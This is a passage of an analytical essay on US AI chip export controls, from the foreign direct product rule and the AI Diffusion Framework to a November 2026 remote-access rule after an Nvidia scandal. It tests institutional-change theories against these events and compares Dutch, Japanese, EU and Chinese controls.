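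Officials also use controls to punish behavior that has little to do with the technology. Presidents Carter and Reagan restricted exports over the trial of a dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. In 2023 the United States put six Chinese aerospace companies on the Entity List after a Chinese balloon crossed the country.

The third reason is that politicians gain more from exposing a dangerous export than from defending a harmless one. In the 1980s, the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Republicans attacked the Biden administration's lists as too short. A former official told Lind and Mastanduno, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard", and also blamed the armed forces and other agencies.

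Their evidence for recent growth includes the 43 countries added in 2023, the 24 types of chipmaking equipment added in 2024, and 80 Chinese companies that the second Trump administration listed in its first months.

This is good evidence that the scope of the controls tends to grow, but a wider scope does not always mean fewer exports. CoCom's members granted more exceptions in the 1970s, and the Biden administration let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix supply their Chinese factories with some restricted equipment. The H200 stayed on the control list even when BIS eased its policy for reviewing exports of the chip. Lind and Mastanduno themselves expect enforcement to weaken as lists lengthen, because officials have more licenses to review and allies lose patience.

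The scope of controls doesn't always grow either. CoCom's members settled on a fairly narrow embargo in the 1960s, and Wassenaar is looser than CoCom was. On paper, repealing the Framework reduced the license requirement for advanced chips from the whole world to about 45 countries. But BIS had been enforcing it for only about 40, so exporters saw the requirement expand.

### The foreign direct product rule

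The foreign direct product rule, the legal device from 1959, has grown more than any other part of the controls. It was a minor provision for most of its history. In May 2020 BIS extended it to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American tools. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, so in August BIS extended the rule to those too.

BIS then moved from targeting a single company to targeting countries. In February 2022 it applied versions of the rule to Russia, in March it added Belarus, and in October it wrote a version for advanced chips going to China. A year later it extended the chip version to the three country groups. It added two more rules in December 2024, mainly to cover chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 it replaced the list of country groups in the chip version with the word "worldwide".

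Path dependence explains much of this sequence. Once lawyers had written a version of the rule for Huawei and foreign manufacturers had learned to comply with it, the next version was easier to write and more likely to work. When Sullivan asked about using the rule against Russia as well as China, he was looking for another use for a tool he already had.

By the definitions in the table, the rules grew mostly by layering, because BIS wrote new text at nearly every step. Many people would call this conversion, since a rule that protected American know-how became a way to cut off a rival's supplies, but conversion leaves the text unchanged.

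Foreign governments disliked these rules but could not block them, so defenders of the older, narrower rule had weak vetoes. Under those conditions, the theory predicts displacement or conversion, depending on how much discretion the old text allowed, rather than the layering that occurred. BIS probably added text because a factory in Taiwan cannot comply with a control unless the rule describes which of its products are covered.

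### The Framework's quotas

The AI Diffusion Framework used these older parts more ambitiously. It divided the world into three groups. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) counts 19 low-risk destinations (including the United States) and 25 embargoed ones, with all others in the third group. Companies from the first group could generally buy chips without a license. BIS kept its existing rules for embargoed countries.

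The new restrictions fell mainly on the middle group, which included Israel, Iceland and much of Eastern Europe, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025). Buyers in these countries had three main routes to advanced chips. The conversions below use the H100's TPP of 15,832.

| Route for the middle group | Limit in TPP | About how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
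| Ordinary licenses, per country, 2025 to 2027 in total | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Approved data center company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

BIS would normally approve ordinary licenses until a country reached its quota, and refuse them after that. A country could still acquire more computing power than its quota, because small orders and chips for approved data centers did not count toward it, and several approved companies could operate in the same country. The quota therefore pushed large buyers to seek approval, which required them to accept inspections of their security and their ties to China.

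American and allied cloud companies could get a broader approval, but they could place at most 25 percent of their computing power outside the low-risk group and at most 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

BIS evidently started from round numbers of H100s. Every figure in its quarterly schedule for approved companies is 15,825, close to the chip's TPP, multiplied by a round number from 40,000 to 320,000. BIS wrote that it had set these figures about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed to train the best models. So for countries such as Israel and India, it adopted something close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected for China.

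### Adoption, neglect and repeal

The Framework took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. BIS called the rule's focus on large clusters "a logical extension" of the earlier controls. The rule looks like layering because it reused the classification numbers and expanded a program for approved data centers that BIS had opened three months earlier. But while earlier controls were meant to keep chips from potential enemies, the quotas added the purpose of limiting how much computing power friendly countries could build. Mahoney and Thelen allow for this, since they say an added layer can change the logic of the whole.

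The theory is less helpful in explaining why BIS chose this form. Several chip and technology companies opposed the rule but could not stop an outgoing administration from publishing it. They got a second chance because BIS gave exporters until May 15 to comply. BIS said the delay would make the rule more predictable, but the delay also left the decision about the rule to Trump's officials, who had been in office for almost four months by then.

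On May 13, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Framework and would write a replacement, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The law firm O'Melveny noted that the controls of 2022 and 2023 remained in place.

Drift is the closest label for the next 18 months, because the text stayed the same and officials neglected it. Under the theory, drift should occur when officials have wide discretion over enforcement but face strong vetoes over new text, as they did here. Kessler could stop enforcement with an instruction to his staff, but a replacement rule needed agreement from other agencies. BIS withdrew a draft rule in March 2026. BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November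 rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split among the agencies.

Drift is an imperfect fit because it normally means that a working rule gradually loses its effect, but exporters never had to comply with the Framework. Officials also announced their neglect in a press release. BIS had lost many experienced staff, so it might have been slow to write a replacement even if nobody had objected.

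In November 2026 BIS deleted most of the Framework, an example of displacement. In the same document it restored the license requirements for the three country groups and added five countries, an example of layering on the 2023 rule. The Vanguard USA quotes BIS as describing the control in the new rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", nearly the same words BIS had used for the Framework.

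The document also contains an example of conversion. The 2023 rule required a license for chips exported "for an entity" based in China. BIS apparently did not think then that this wording covered rented computing power, since it was still asking how to regulate such rentals. In 2026 BIS decided that the wording had covered some rentals all along, and it told companies that had broken the rule to report themselves.

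### What would count against the theory?

A single document can therefore be an example of displacement, layering and conversion, depending on which part we examine. Capoccia sees a related problem in deciding whether gradual change has transformed an institution, because the answer can become a matter of definition when scholars disagree about what the institution is essentially for. He also warns that theories of gradual change can make institutions seem so easy to reshape that the institutions themselves no longer explain much.

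Examples of layering are especially weak evidence for the theory, because almost every amendment to a regulation adds something and leaves something else in place. The theory explains changes, rather than just labeling them, only if the answers to its two questions predict which form a change will take. Testing that requires answering the questions before looking at the outcome.

The events of 2025 and 2026 show how hard that is. Besides the new reading of the 2023 rule, officials licensed the H20 in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue and used export law to shut off Anthropic's models. Both actions used old powers for new ends, so they look like conversion, which the theory predicts when defenders of the old practice are too weak to block change. The defenders do seem to have been weak, since the agencies had lost staff and influence. But the theory explains the long neglect of the Framework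 only if somebody had a strong veto during the same months.

A defender of the theory could answer that the vetoes applied to different things. Other agencies could hold up a published rule, but they could not stop the president from making a deal or the commerce secretary from sending a letter. I find this plausible, and Mahoney and Thelen say that an actor may have a veto over one institution and not another. But this explanation came after the fact, and anyone who can choose the relevant veto afterward can make the theory fit almost any outcome.

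The theory fails more clearly on the technical limit for chips. The TPP threshold of 4,800 leaves little discretion, so the theory predicts that officials who wanted to allow H200 sales would have replaced it if its defenders were weak after January 2025. Instead, they kept it and changed the review policy. Path dependence might explain their choice, but they may also have wanted to keep deciding on each sale, since a higher limit would have let Nvidia export without their approval.

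A fairer test would need a change in veto power that everyone could see in advance. Suppose Congress passed a law requiring its approval before BIS could loosen a chip control or apply one to a new purpose. Under the theory, officials who wanted more sales would then rely on added exceptions and weak enforcement. If they kept converting old rules to new purposes as freely as in 2025 and 2026, and Congress did not stop them, that would count against the claim that vetoes determine how rules change.

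## Can theories of sudden policy change explain when the rules are revised?

Theories of gradual change deal more with what form a revision takes than with when it happens. BIS said in May 2025 that it would replace the AI Diffusion Framework but did not release the replacement until November 16, 2026. Four days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Two theories of sudden change help to check whether the scandal produced the rule, because they differ over what a scandal can do.

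### Kingdon's windows

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the multiple streams framework in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). *Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) explains Kingdon's view that people in and outside government often develop proposals for various reasons, then wait for a problem to attach them to.

Kingdon separates three "streams" that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, officials come to feel they must deal with a condition they had tolerated, perhaps because an indicator worsens or a focusing event such as an accident occurs. People can frame the same condition in several ways. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, was a health problem, a civil rights problem and an economic problem. In the policy stream, specialists discuss and combine proposals, and the proposals that survive tend to be feasible,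 affordable and acceptable to those who must adopt them. The political stream consists of elections, changes of government, interest groups and the public mood.

A policy window opens when a crisis or a political change makes officials receptive to new proposals. A policy entrepreneur, someone willing to put effort into a particular proposal, can then present it as the answer. Windows close quickly because officials have many other issues to deal with. Herweg and colleagues add that a proposal needs a supporter in high office, who may have to offer concessions or combine several measures to get it adopted.

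### Baumgartner and Jones's long calm

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) to explain why a policy can stay almost the same for decades and then change drastically. They argue that a small group of officials, legislators and companies usually controls policy in a field, and outsiders don't interfere because they accept a favorable picture of it. Critics try to change that picture and to take the issue to a different "venue", such as another agency, a court or a new congressional committee. If they succeed, the people who join the debate draw in others, and the old arrangement can collapse quickly.

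One of their main examples is American nuclear power. In the 1950s, a friendly agency and a friendly congressional committee promoted it as cheap and modern. By the mid-1970s, critics had drawn attention to its dangers and taken their case to courts, states and other committees. The accident at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, after much of the change had already taken place.

In later work, Jones and Baumgartner emphasized friction more. Governments ignore a growing problem while acting is difficult, and then often do a great deal at once. Their decisions should therefore include many tiny changes, a few enormous ones, and fewer moderate ones than in a normal distribution.

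Neither theory can predict when the rules will change, but they differ on what to expect when a rule follows a scandal. Kingdon would expect the text to come from a proposal that somebody had already prepared, possibly for another problem, and the change could be large or small. Baumgartner and Jones would expect a large change after a long period of stability, made by people who had not controlled the policy before. They would also expect more changes while those newcomers stay involved, whereas Kingdon's policy window soon closes.

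### Proposals in waiting

Proposals to control rented computing power were several years old by November 2026. BIS asked cloud companies about the subject in 2023. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, but the Senate did not. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version, the Remote Access Security Act, in 2025, and the House passed it in January 2026. Global News describes Senate proposals that would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips after export, let Congress review licenses for advanced chips going to China, and compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

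The country controls also followed earlier promises and drafts. Jeffrey Kessler had promised that the Framework's replacement would serve trusted countries while keeping the technology from adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that officials had drafted a rule requiring licenses for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand. BIS withdrew a draft in March 2026. A draft of the final rule reportedly covered seven countries, but the published text names five.

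### How an old investigation became a scandal

Officials had also known about Megaspeed for two years. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Commerce agents and Singapore law enforcement inspected Megaspeed, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Global News reports these dates from a joint statement by the two departments. In Kingdon's terms, Megaspeed was a condition that had not yet become a public problem.

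That changed on October 29, 2026, when, according to Observer, The New York Times reported that American officials knew of Huang's connection to a Megaspeed executive and had concluded that the executive was passing information to Beijing. China's foreign ministry denied it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says the executive left in 2025. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Huang later told Congress he had not believed the executive was a Chinese agent and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

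Politics changed within days. In the midterm elections on November 3, Democrats won control of Congress from January, and with it the power to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Republicans were demanding answers as well, and the chairs of three House committees asked Huang to a briefing. Huang resigned on November 12. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that his department, the State and War Departments and the trade representative's office had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. He added that the decision belonged to Commerce, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.)

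BIS released the rule the following Monday, November 16, and it took effect on November 19.

### What the rule requires

Under the limit of 12 million TPP, a data center can rent at most 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a license. For Nvidia's newer B200, National Law Review puts the number at 334. Twelve million is exactly 2,500 times the 4,800 limit for a single chip, although that may be a coincidence.

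A Chinese company could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 with 757 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 chips with the same computing power, so 757 would need about five months at similar efficiency. But training a model at the Framework's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take them about ten years. The limit applies to each data center or linked group of data centers, so a company could in principle rent 757 chips from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model on all of them, but it could run many copies of a finished one.

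Data centers have to consider whom their customers are working for. If a Japanese firm rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, for example, that computing power can count toward the limit. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), it is unclear whether an operator must add up the computing power it provides to separate restricted customers. The answer could determine whether many data centers need a license.

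Operators that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to such companies must have a license, not just a pending application, by February 17, 2027 to continue. Given the licensing delays of 2025, the 90 days allowed leave little time to spare.

Exports to Malaysia and four other countries now require a license, and BIS can extend the requirement to more countries. Law firms disagree about whether the United Arab Emirates is among the newly covered destinations. Holland & Knight includes it, but Greenberg Traurig says an earlier rule had already given the UAE its own, more favorable treatment. Exports to the UAE already required a license, so it is a special case rather than a new addition.

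The exemption for recipients with an American parent company gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in those five markets, though not in serving Chinese customers.

The exception for commercial recommender systems is narrow in purpose but has no size limit. A Chinese shopping company can rent any number of chips to rank products for its users, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. If the same system also writes product descriptions, it no longer qualifies. BIS reasons that ranking products is less dangerous than training advanced models, but the chips can do both, so enforcement depends on knowing what a customer is running.

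The rule also restricts chip manufacturing. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that certain advanced chips from unapproved designers are controlled data center chips. Designers in China, the five newly covered countries and many others now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Holland & Knight warns of immediate disruption for Israeli designers, who cannot qualify as "authorized" and need a separate approval.

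### An agency that distanced itself from its own rule

Although the rule was issued in Kessler's name, BIS distanced itself from it by naming the Treasury Department and the National Security Council as its authors. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called this unprecedented and thought it might reflect a breakdown in coordination between agencies, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which summarizes a South China Morning Post report.

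Direct evidence that Commerce resisted listing Megaspeed comes from Bessent's account and from President Trump, who said on November 16 that there were "two different views" and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The evidence that Commerce resisted the rule itself is weaker and consists mainly of the announcement. The bureaucratic politics model describes disputes of this kind. The dispute over Megaspeed had lasted for months before the scandal broke, which is the important fact for explaining the timing.

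Commerce may also have had legal reasons to hesitate, since BIS's own opinions had long treated rented computing power as outside its rules. In the rule, BIS tries to avoid this problem by regulating the chips rather than the service. If a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer of the chips, which the EAR already cover. WilmerHale, which doubts BIS's authority for parts of the rule, points out that the 90-day provision does not identify the prohibition that a license would lift for the data center.

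BIS's claim that its 2023 control already covered some rentals is harder to defend. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". Wiley Rein disagrees with BIS in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), saying that American controls did not bar data centers from providing such remote access before November. A defender of BIS could answer that the old opinions concerned cloud computing in general, while the 2023 wording, "for an entity", was new and broad.

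### Existence, timing or content?

Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy at the National Security Council under Biden, said the controversy around Huang drove the rule. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* also links the rule to the controversy. But most parts of the rule had origins before October 29, and several have little to do with the allegations.

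| Provision | Earlier history | Connection to the Megaspeed allegations |
|---|---|---|
| License for data centers serving Chinese companies | BIS's questions in 2023; House bills in 2024 and 2026 | Indirect: Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies, but officials suspect it of smuggling |
| License for Malaysia and Thailand | Draft reported in July 2025 | Direct for Malaysia |
| License for Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil | Unclear; a draft reportedly covered seven countries | Direct for Singapore |
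| Tighter presumption for chip designers | Presumption created in January 2025 | None |
| End of the Framework | Announced in May 2025 | None |

The scandal therefore explains little of the content. The main suspicion about Megaspeed is that chips went to China, and Singapore's government, for instance, investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia had gone somewhere else. The most novel provision, however, concerns rented computing power, which fits Kingdon's idea of a solution in search of a problem. Tracking chips after export, as one Senate proposal would have required, would address the suspected diversion more directly than counting how much computing power a data center rents out.

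If the report of a seven-country draft is right, the scandal also does not explain why the list of countries got shorter. An uproar over diversion should have made officials add countries. Removing two looks more like the kind of concession Herweg and colleagues expect when a supporter in high office tries to get a proposal adopted.

The case that the scandal affected the rule's timing is much stronger. After an 18-month delay, the rule came out 18 days after the first report. Officials could hardly have written and agreed on 132 pages of technical rules in those 18 days, so they must have had much of the text ready. The scandal could have prompted its release in several ways. It made Commerce's caution embarrassing and gave Bessent a reason to criticize the department in public. It also temporarily removed Huang, whom Observer calls the most influential corporate voice in the dispute over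 AI chips. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, and the rule came out and took effect during those 11 days.

The midterms probably mattered mainly because, once they were over, the administration could expect hostile hearings in January and could defend itself better with a rule already in force. Officials who wanted to impress voters would have acted before November 3.

The release date does not fit this account very well. Trump left for Asia that day and expected to meet President Xi Jinping on November 19, when the rule took effect. China's foreign ministry complained that the rule violated an understanding between the two countries. An administration worried about its truce with Beijing had an obvious reason to wait a week. Perhaps the domestic pressure was too strong, or perhaps some officials wanted the rule in place before the talks. If those officials had planned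 the release around the trip, the scandal would explain much less of the timing.

It is harder to judge whether there would have been a rule at all without the scandal. The Framework was still in the EAR, so BIS would eventually have had to publish something to remove it. But it could have done so without the data center control, and Commerce had a good excuse for leaving that to Congress while Lawler's bill was in the Senate. It is plausible that the scandal led the administration to impose the control immediately, at greater legal risk, instead of waiting for Congress, which might have authorized it later. The earlier drafts would help to settle this. The scandal probably changed only the date if the version that BIS withdrew in March 2026 already contained the data center control, but it changed the content as well if officials added the control after October 29.

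### Was there an equilibrium to punctuate?

Baumgartner and Jones's theory seems a poor fit at first, because it expects long periods of stability between sudden changes, and BIS has revised the chip controls nearly every year since 2022. Greenberg Traurig notes that the November rule left the technical limits for chips unchanged, and BIS presented the rule's main control as an extension of existing ones. Officials' view of the policy had not obviously changed either. On the day of the release, Trump defended sales of less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing".

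The theory explains remote access much better when that issue is considered on its own. BIS's position that renting out computing power is not an export lasted almost 18 years, from January 2009. Then officials from outside Commerce wrote a rule that made a large exception to it, which is the change of venue the theory describes. As with nuclear power, attention had been growing for years before the event that people remember. Friction could also explain why so many measures appeared in one document after BIS had failed for so long to publish anything.

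Whether the controls appear to change suddenly depends on what one counts. The 4,800 limit has not moved since 2022, the list of countries has changed in jumps, and BIS continually adds companies to the Entity List. A proper test would classify every amendment to the chip controls by size and check whether small and very large changes outnumber moderate ones. The dozen or so major decisions since 2022 are too few for such a test.

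Kingdon's framework has the opposite weakness of fitting too easily. Any rule has a problem, a text and a political setting, and anyone who pushed for it can be called an entrepreneur afterward. Bessent looks like one in November 2026, but so do Lawler and the officials on the National Security Council. The framework's prediction that the text should be older than the crisis is easier to disprove, and it mostly holds here. It also held in 2022, when the crisis over Taiwan made it easier to take a decision that officials had already prepared.

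Many other revisions did not follow a scandal. Biden's officials planned to update the controls about once a year, which explains the October 2023 revision without a policy window. They published the December 2024 rules and the Framework between losing an election and leaving office, when they knew they had little time left. Trump's officials dropped the Framework two days before companies had to comply with it. Deadlines and handovers of power explain these dates better than public attention does, although Kingdon's theory does allow for changes of government.

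### What followed

In late November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, a step Bessent said other agencies had wanted for months. On November 30, after Huang's return, Nvidia promised to hire a chief compliance officer and require customers to use software that tracks its chips. Congress had not yet made a similar tracking requirement law.

Two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours on December 1. He said that Nvidia complies with export law and had not sold advanced chips to companies it believed were diverting them to China. The next day the committees questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the two accounts differed "in a number of places" (bdnews24, *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang in interview, US lawmakers say*, 2026). According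 to the government's statement, Nvidia cut off Megaspeed in June 2025, but Teter reportedly said that he ordered the block in October.

Teter's interview also produced new evidence that Chinese buyers had a chance to comment on an earlier rule that was supposed to restrain them. Around early 2026, Kessler gave Teter the proposed security conditions for H200 sales to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies, collected their edits, and presented their position on a call with American agencies at Kessler's request. The committee's summary, written by its Republican majority, says that these companies "helped write" the conditions. That goes further than the testimony, since it was unclear whether Commerce accepted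 any of the edits, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 10 and then withdrew. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to compel him, and a White House official said Lutnick would accept a new date, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, plans public hearings after January and wants to question Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and members of Nvidia's board.

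The policy window was still open in early December, and people who had paid little attention to export licensing were getting involved, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. Hearings do not change a rule, but two upcoming decisions could. BIS will decide whether to approve data centers that need a license by February 17, and the new Congress will decide whether to take up remote access again. If BIS approves most of those applications, Chinese companies will keep much of the rented computing power that the rule was meant to limit.

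## Why do other governments write different rules?

We need to compare American controls with other governments' rules to see how much their content depends on American politics. Japan and the Netherlands, which also make equipment that Chinese chip factories need, saw the same Chinese military buildup but wrote narrower rules than the United States. The European Union has left most such decisions to its members. China has copied several American legal devices and used them against American companies.

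### Control over a chokepoint

One explanation is that governments restrict what they can. Farrell and Newman (2019) observe in *Weaponized Interdependence* that economic networks tend to have a few hubs with far more connections than anyone else. A government with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what others are doing (the "panopticon effect") or to cut them off (the "chokepoint effect").

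Such a government also needs domestic institutions that let it give orders to the companies running the hub. Farrell and Newman compare the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers with the internet. In the messaging system, the United States and its allies could demand information and also exclude a country, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could get information from American companies but had no domestic institutions for making them cut other countries off.

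Applied to chips, the theory predicts that only a few governments will adopt serious controls and that they will choose items with very few suppliers, which are not always the items with the greatest military value. Edward Fishman argues in Foreign Affairs that a country needs a near monopoly, not just the largest share of a market. He puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 85 percent and China's share of rare-earth refining at roughly 90 percent. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* gives US Geological Survey estimates for other minerals.

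| Item | Position of the leading supplier | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia: over 85 percent of the market | The United States has required licenses for China since 2022 |
| Most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML of the Netherlands: the only maker | The Dutch government has kept them out of China |
| Rare earths | China: about 90 percent of refining | China announced broad controls in October 2025, then suspended them |
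| Gallium | China: 99 percent of primary production | China banned exports to the United States in 2024, then paused the ban |
| Antimony | China: 36 percent of mining | The same |
| AI models | Several American and Chinese developers | The United States controlled some closed weights on paper until 2026; China has drafted a control |

The first four items fit the prediction well. Antimony fits less well, although China's share of mining may understate its position if it also processes imported ore. AI models hardly fit, because neither country could stop the other from using good ones.

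The US and Chinese governments also use export controls to learn who has the technology. This panopticon effect is easy to miss because most arguments about the controls concern sales. The US rule of November 2026 requires exporters to collect data centers' records of customer checks and to report some shipments to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A month earlier, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) told exporters of 40 technologies to register their transactions.

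The theory explains governments' power to impose controls better than it explains when they use it. For example, ASML had its monopoly for years before the Dutch government restricted exports of the company's older machines.

### What the Netherlands and Japan left out

In October 2022 the United States imposed export controls without its allies. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* reports that an American official told Reuters the controls would become less effective over time if other countries did not join. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reportedly agreed to restrict exports of their own companies' equipment. The three governments did not publish the terms, so the rules that followed are the best evidence of what they agreed.

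The Dutch government was already withholding ASML's most advanced machines from China when it issued its rule in June 2023. The rule required licenses for the better models of the previous generation and for some machines that deposit thin layers of material. Japan's controls covered 23 types of equipment for steps such as cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. Neither government named China as the target.

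Both adopted much narrower controls than the United States. They had no real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so they could not claim the same authority over goods made in third countries. Neither had publicly put Chinese AI and chip companies on a list like the Entity List. Japan's list covers only organizations involved in weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. The United States also requires Americans to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China, even if no American goods are involved. Its allies mostly lack this power.

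Gaps in the law explain part of the difference, but CSIS points out that these allies can generally add items to their control lists without waiting for an international agreement. They could therefore have covered more machines than they did.

A shared view of the threat can't explain the gap either. If the Dutch and Japanese governments had feared China's chip industry as much as Washington did, they would probably have acted earlier and covered more. They may have shared enough of the concern to listen to Washington, since the Dutch government used a legal power meant for public security.

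American pressure explains the timing better. The reported agreement came about three months after the American rule, and the Dutch again followed the United States in a later dispute over older ASML machines. The Dutch limit covered machines that align one layer of a chip with the next to within 1.5 nanometers. In October 2023 BIS extended its own control to machines accurate to within 2.4 nanometers if they were going to advanced Chinese factories, contained any American parts, and came from a country that did not control them itself. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring licenses for those machines too, so ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington. A government that wants to keep control of licensing decisions for its most important company has a reason to match an American rule, even if it would not have written one on its own.

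Commercial interest probably explains where the Netherlands set its first limit on machine exports. The rule left out machines that Chinese factories could still buy in large numbers. ASML reported that China's share of its system sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, partly because it was filling old orders. The first rule therefore did not cause an immediate collapse in sales, though a stricter one might have. This evidence is circumstantial, and Dutch records of what ASML asked for and what American officials demanded would be much better.

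China also tried to influence the decision. Its ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, warned that China "won't just swallow this". Three days after the Dutch government published its rule, China announced license requirements for gallium and germanium. The Dutch government kept its controls and later widened them, although the threat may have discouraged a broader initial rule.

### Three political systems

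Bradford, Li and Waxman argue in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (2025) that threats and power help explain the competition over chips, but that the usual accounts leave out domestic institutions. The United States, China and the EU all want to protect their technology and rely less on rivals. But each one's constitution, legal institutions and relations with industry make some policies easier to adopt than others. Bradford and colleagues expect the United States to keep favoring export controls run by the executive branch over large-scale industrial policy. They expect China to emphasize state-led investment and the EU to rely mostly on national measures while trying to replace them with a common strategy.

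The prediction for the United States fits the law, because BIS can issue controls under its existing powers, whereas subsidies need money from Congress. The difference is one of degree, since Congress did fund chipmaking through the CHIPS and Science Act.

The EU is the strongest example of how the division of legal powers shapes export controls. Its treaties give the Union exclusive power over trade policy but leave national security to each member, and export controls involve both. The members share a list of controlled goods, mostly taken from international agreements, but each government decides on its own companies' licenses. Article 9 of Regulation 2021/821, which the Netherlands used in 2023, also lets a member control items that aren't on the list for reasons of public security or human rights.

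As a result, one government made the most important European decision about chip exports. That gave Washington fewer people to persuade, but it left gaps. German companies supply the lasers and optics for ASML's most advanced machines, and the Dutch rule did not bind them. Other EU members may apply Dutch controls to their own exporters but don't have to. The EU also has no equivalent of the Entity List, so blacklisting a Chinese chip company would require sanctions, which all 27 governments must agree to.

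The EU can act together when its members already agree. In 2025 the European Commission added some chipmaking equipment to the EU's common control list, although the Wassenaar Arrangement had not formally adopted those controls. The addition came two years after the Dutch rule, which is roughly what we would expect if the division of powers slows common action without preventing it.

Bradford and colleagues also expect domestic constraints to restrain the competition, because companies and voters bear some of its costs. The licensing of Nvidia's H20 and H200 fits this expectation, but the November 2026 rule on remote access does not, because domestic politics pushed officials toward a stricter control that month. More broadly, formal institutions change slowly, so they can help explain why the Dutch and American rules differ, but not why the United States both tightened and loosened its own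 controls under the same statute.

### How China built its controls

Since at least 2001, China's government has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), recent additions have mostly been in fields where China dominates world production, such as rare earth processing, magnets and battery materials. Politics has affected the catalogue too. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American assets. The addition gave Beijing a say in any sale.

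China has also adopted at least five economic security laws since 2020, by CSIS's count. Its Export Control Law lets officials require a license for unlisted items when their use would endanger "national security or national interests", a standard that covers almost anything. An October 2024 regulation created a Chinese equivalent of the US Entity List.

China's closest imitation of American controls came in October 2025. Ten days after BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, which covers companies at least half owned by listed ones, MOFCOM announced controls on rare earths, batteries and other materials. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a ministry spokesman presented them partly as an answer to the American rule. China adopted a similar 50 percent test for affiliates and claimed jurisdiction over goods made abroad with Chinese technology.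 It also covered certain foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25 percent.

Most Chinese retaliation has been narrower and has resembled the measure it answered. In June 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) restricted exports to ten American organizations after the United States expanded its list of "Chinese military companies" (MOFCOM 2026). In July MOFCOM listed 14 European organizations the day after the EU sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. In August China tightened controls on exports of drone-related items to the United States after American regulators restricted foreign drones and other equipment, according to *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) by CISTEC, a Japanese center for trade security.

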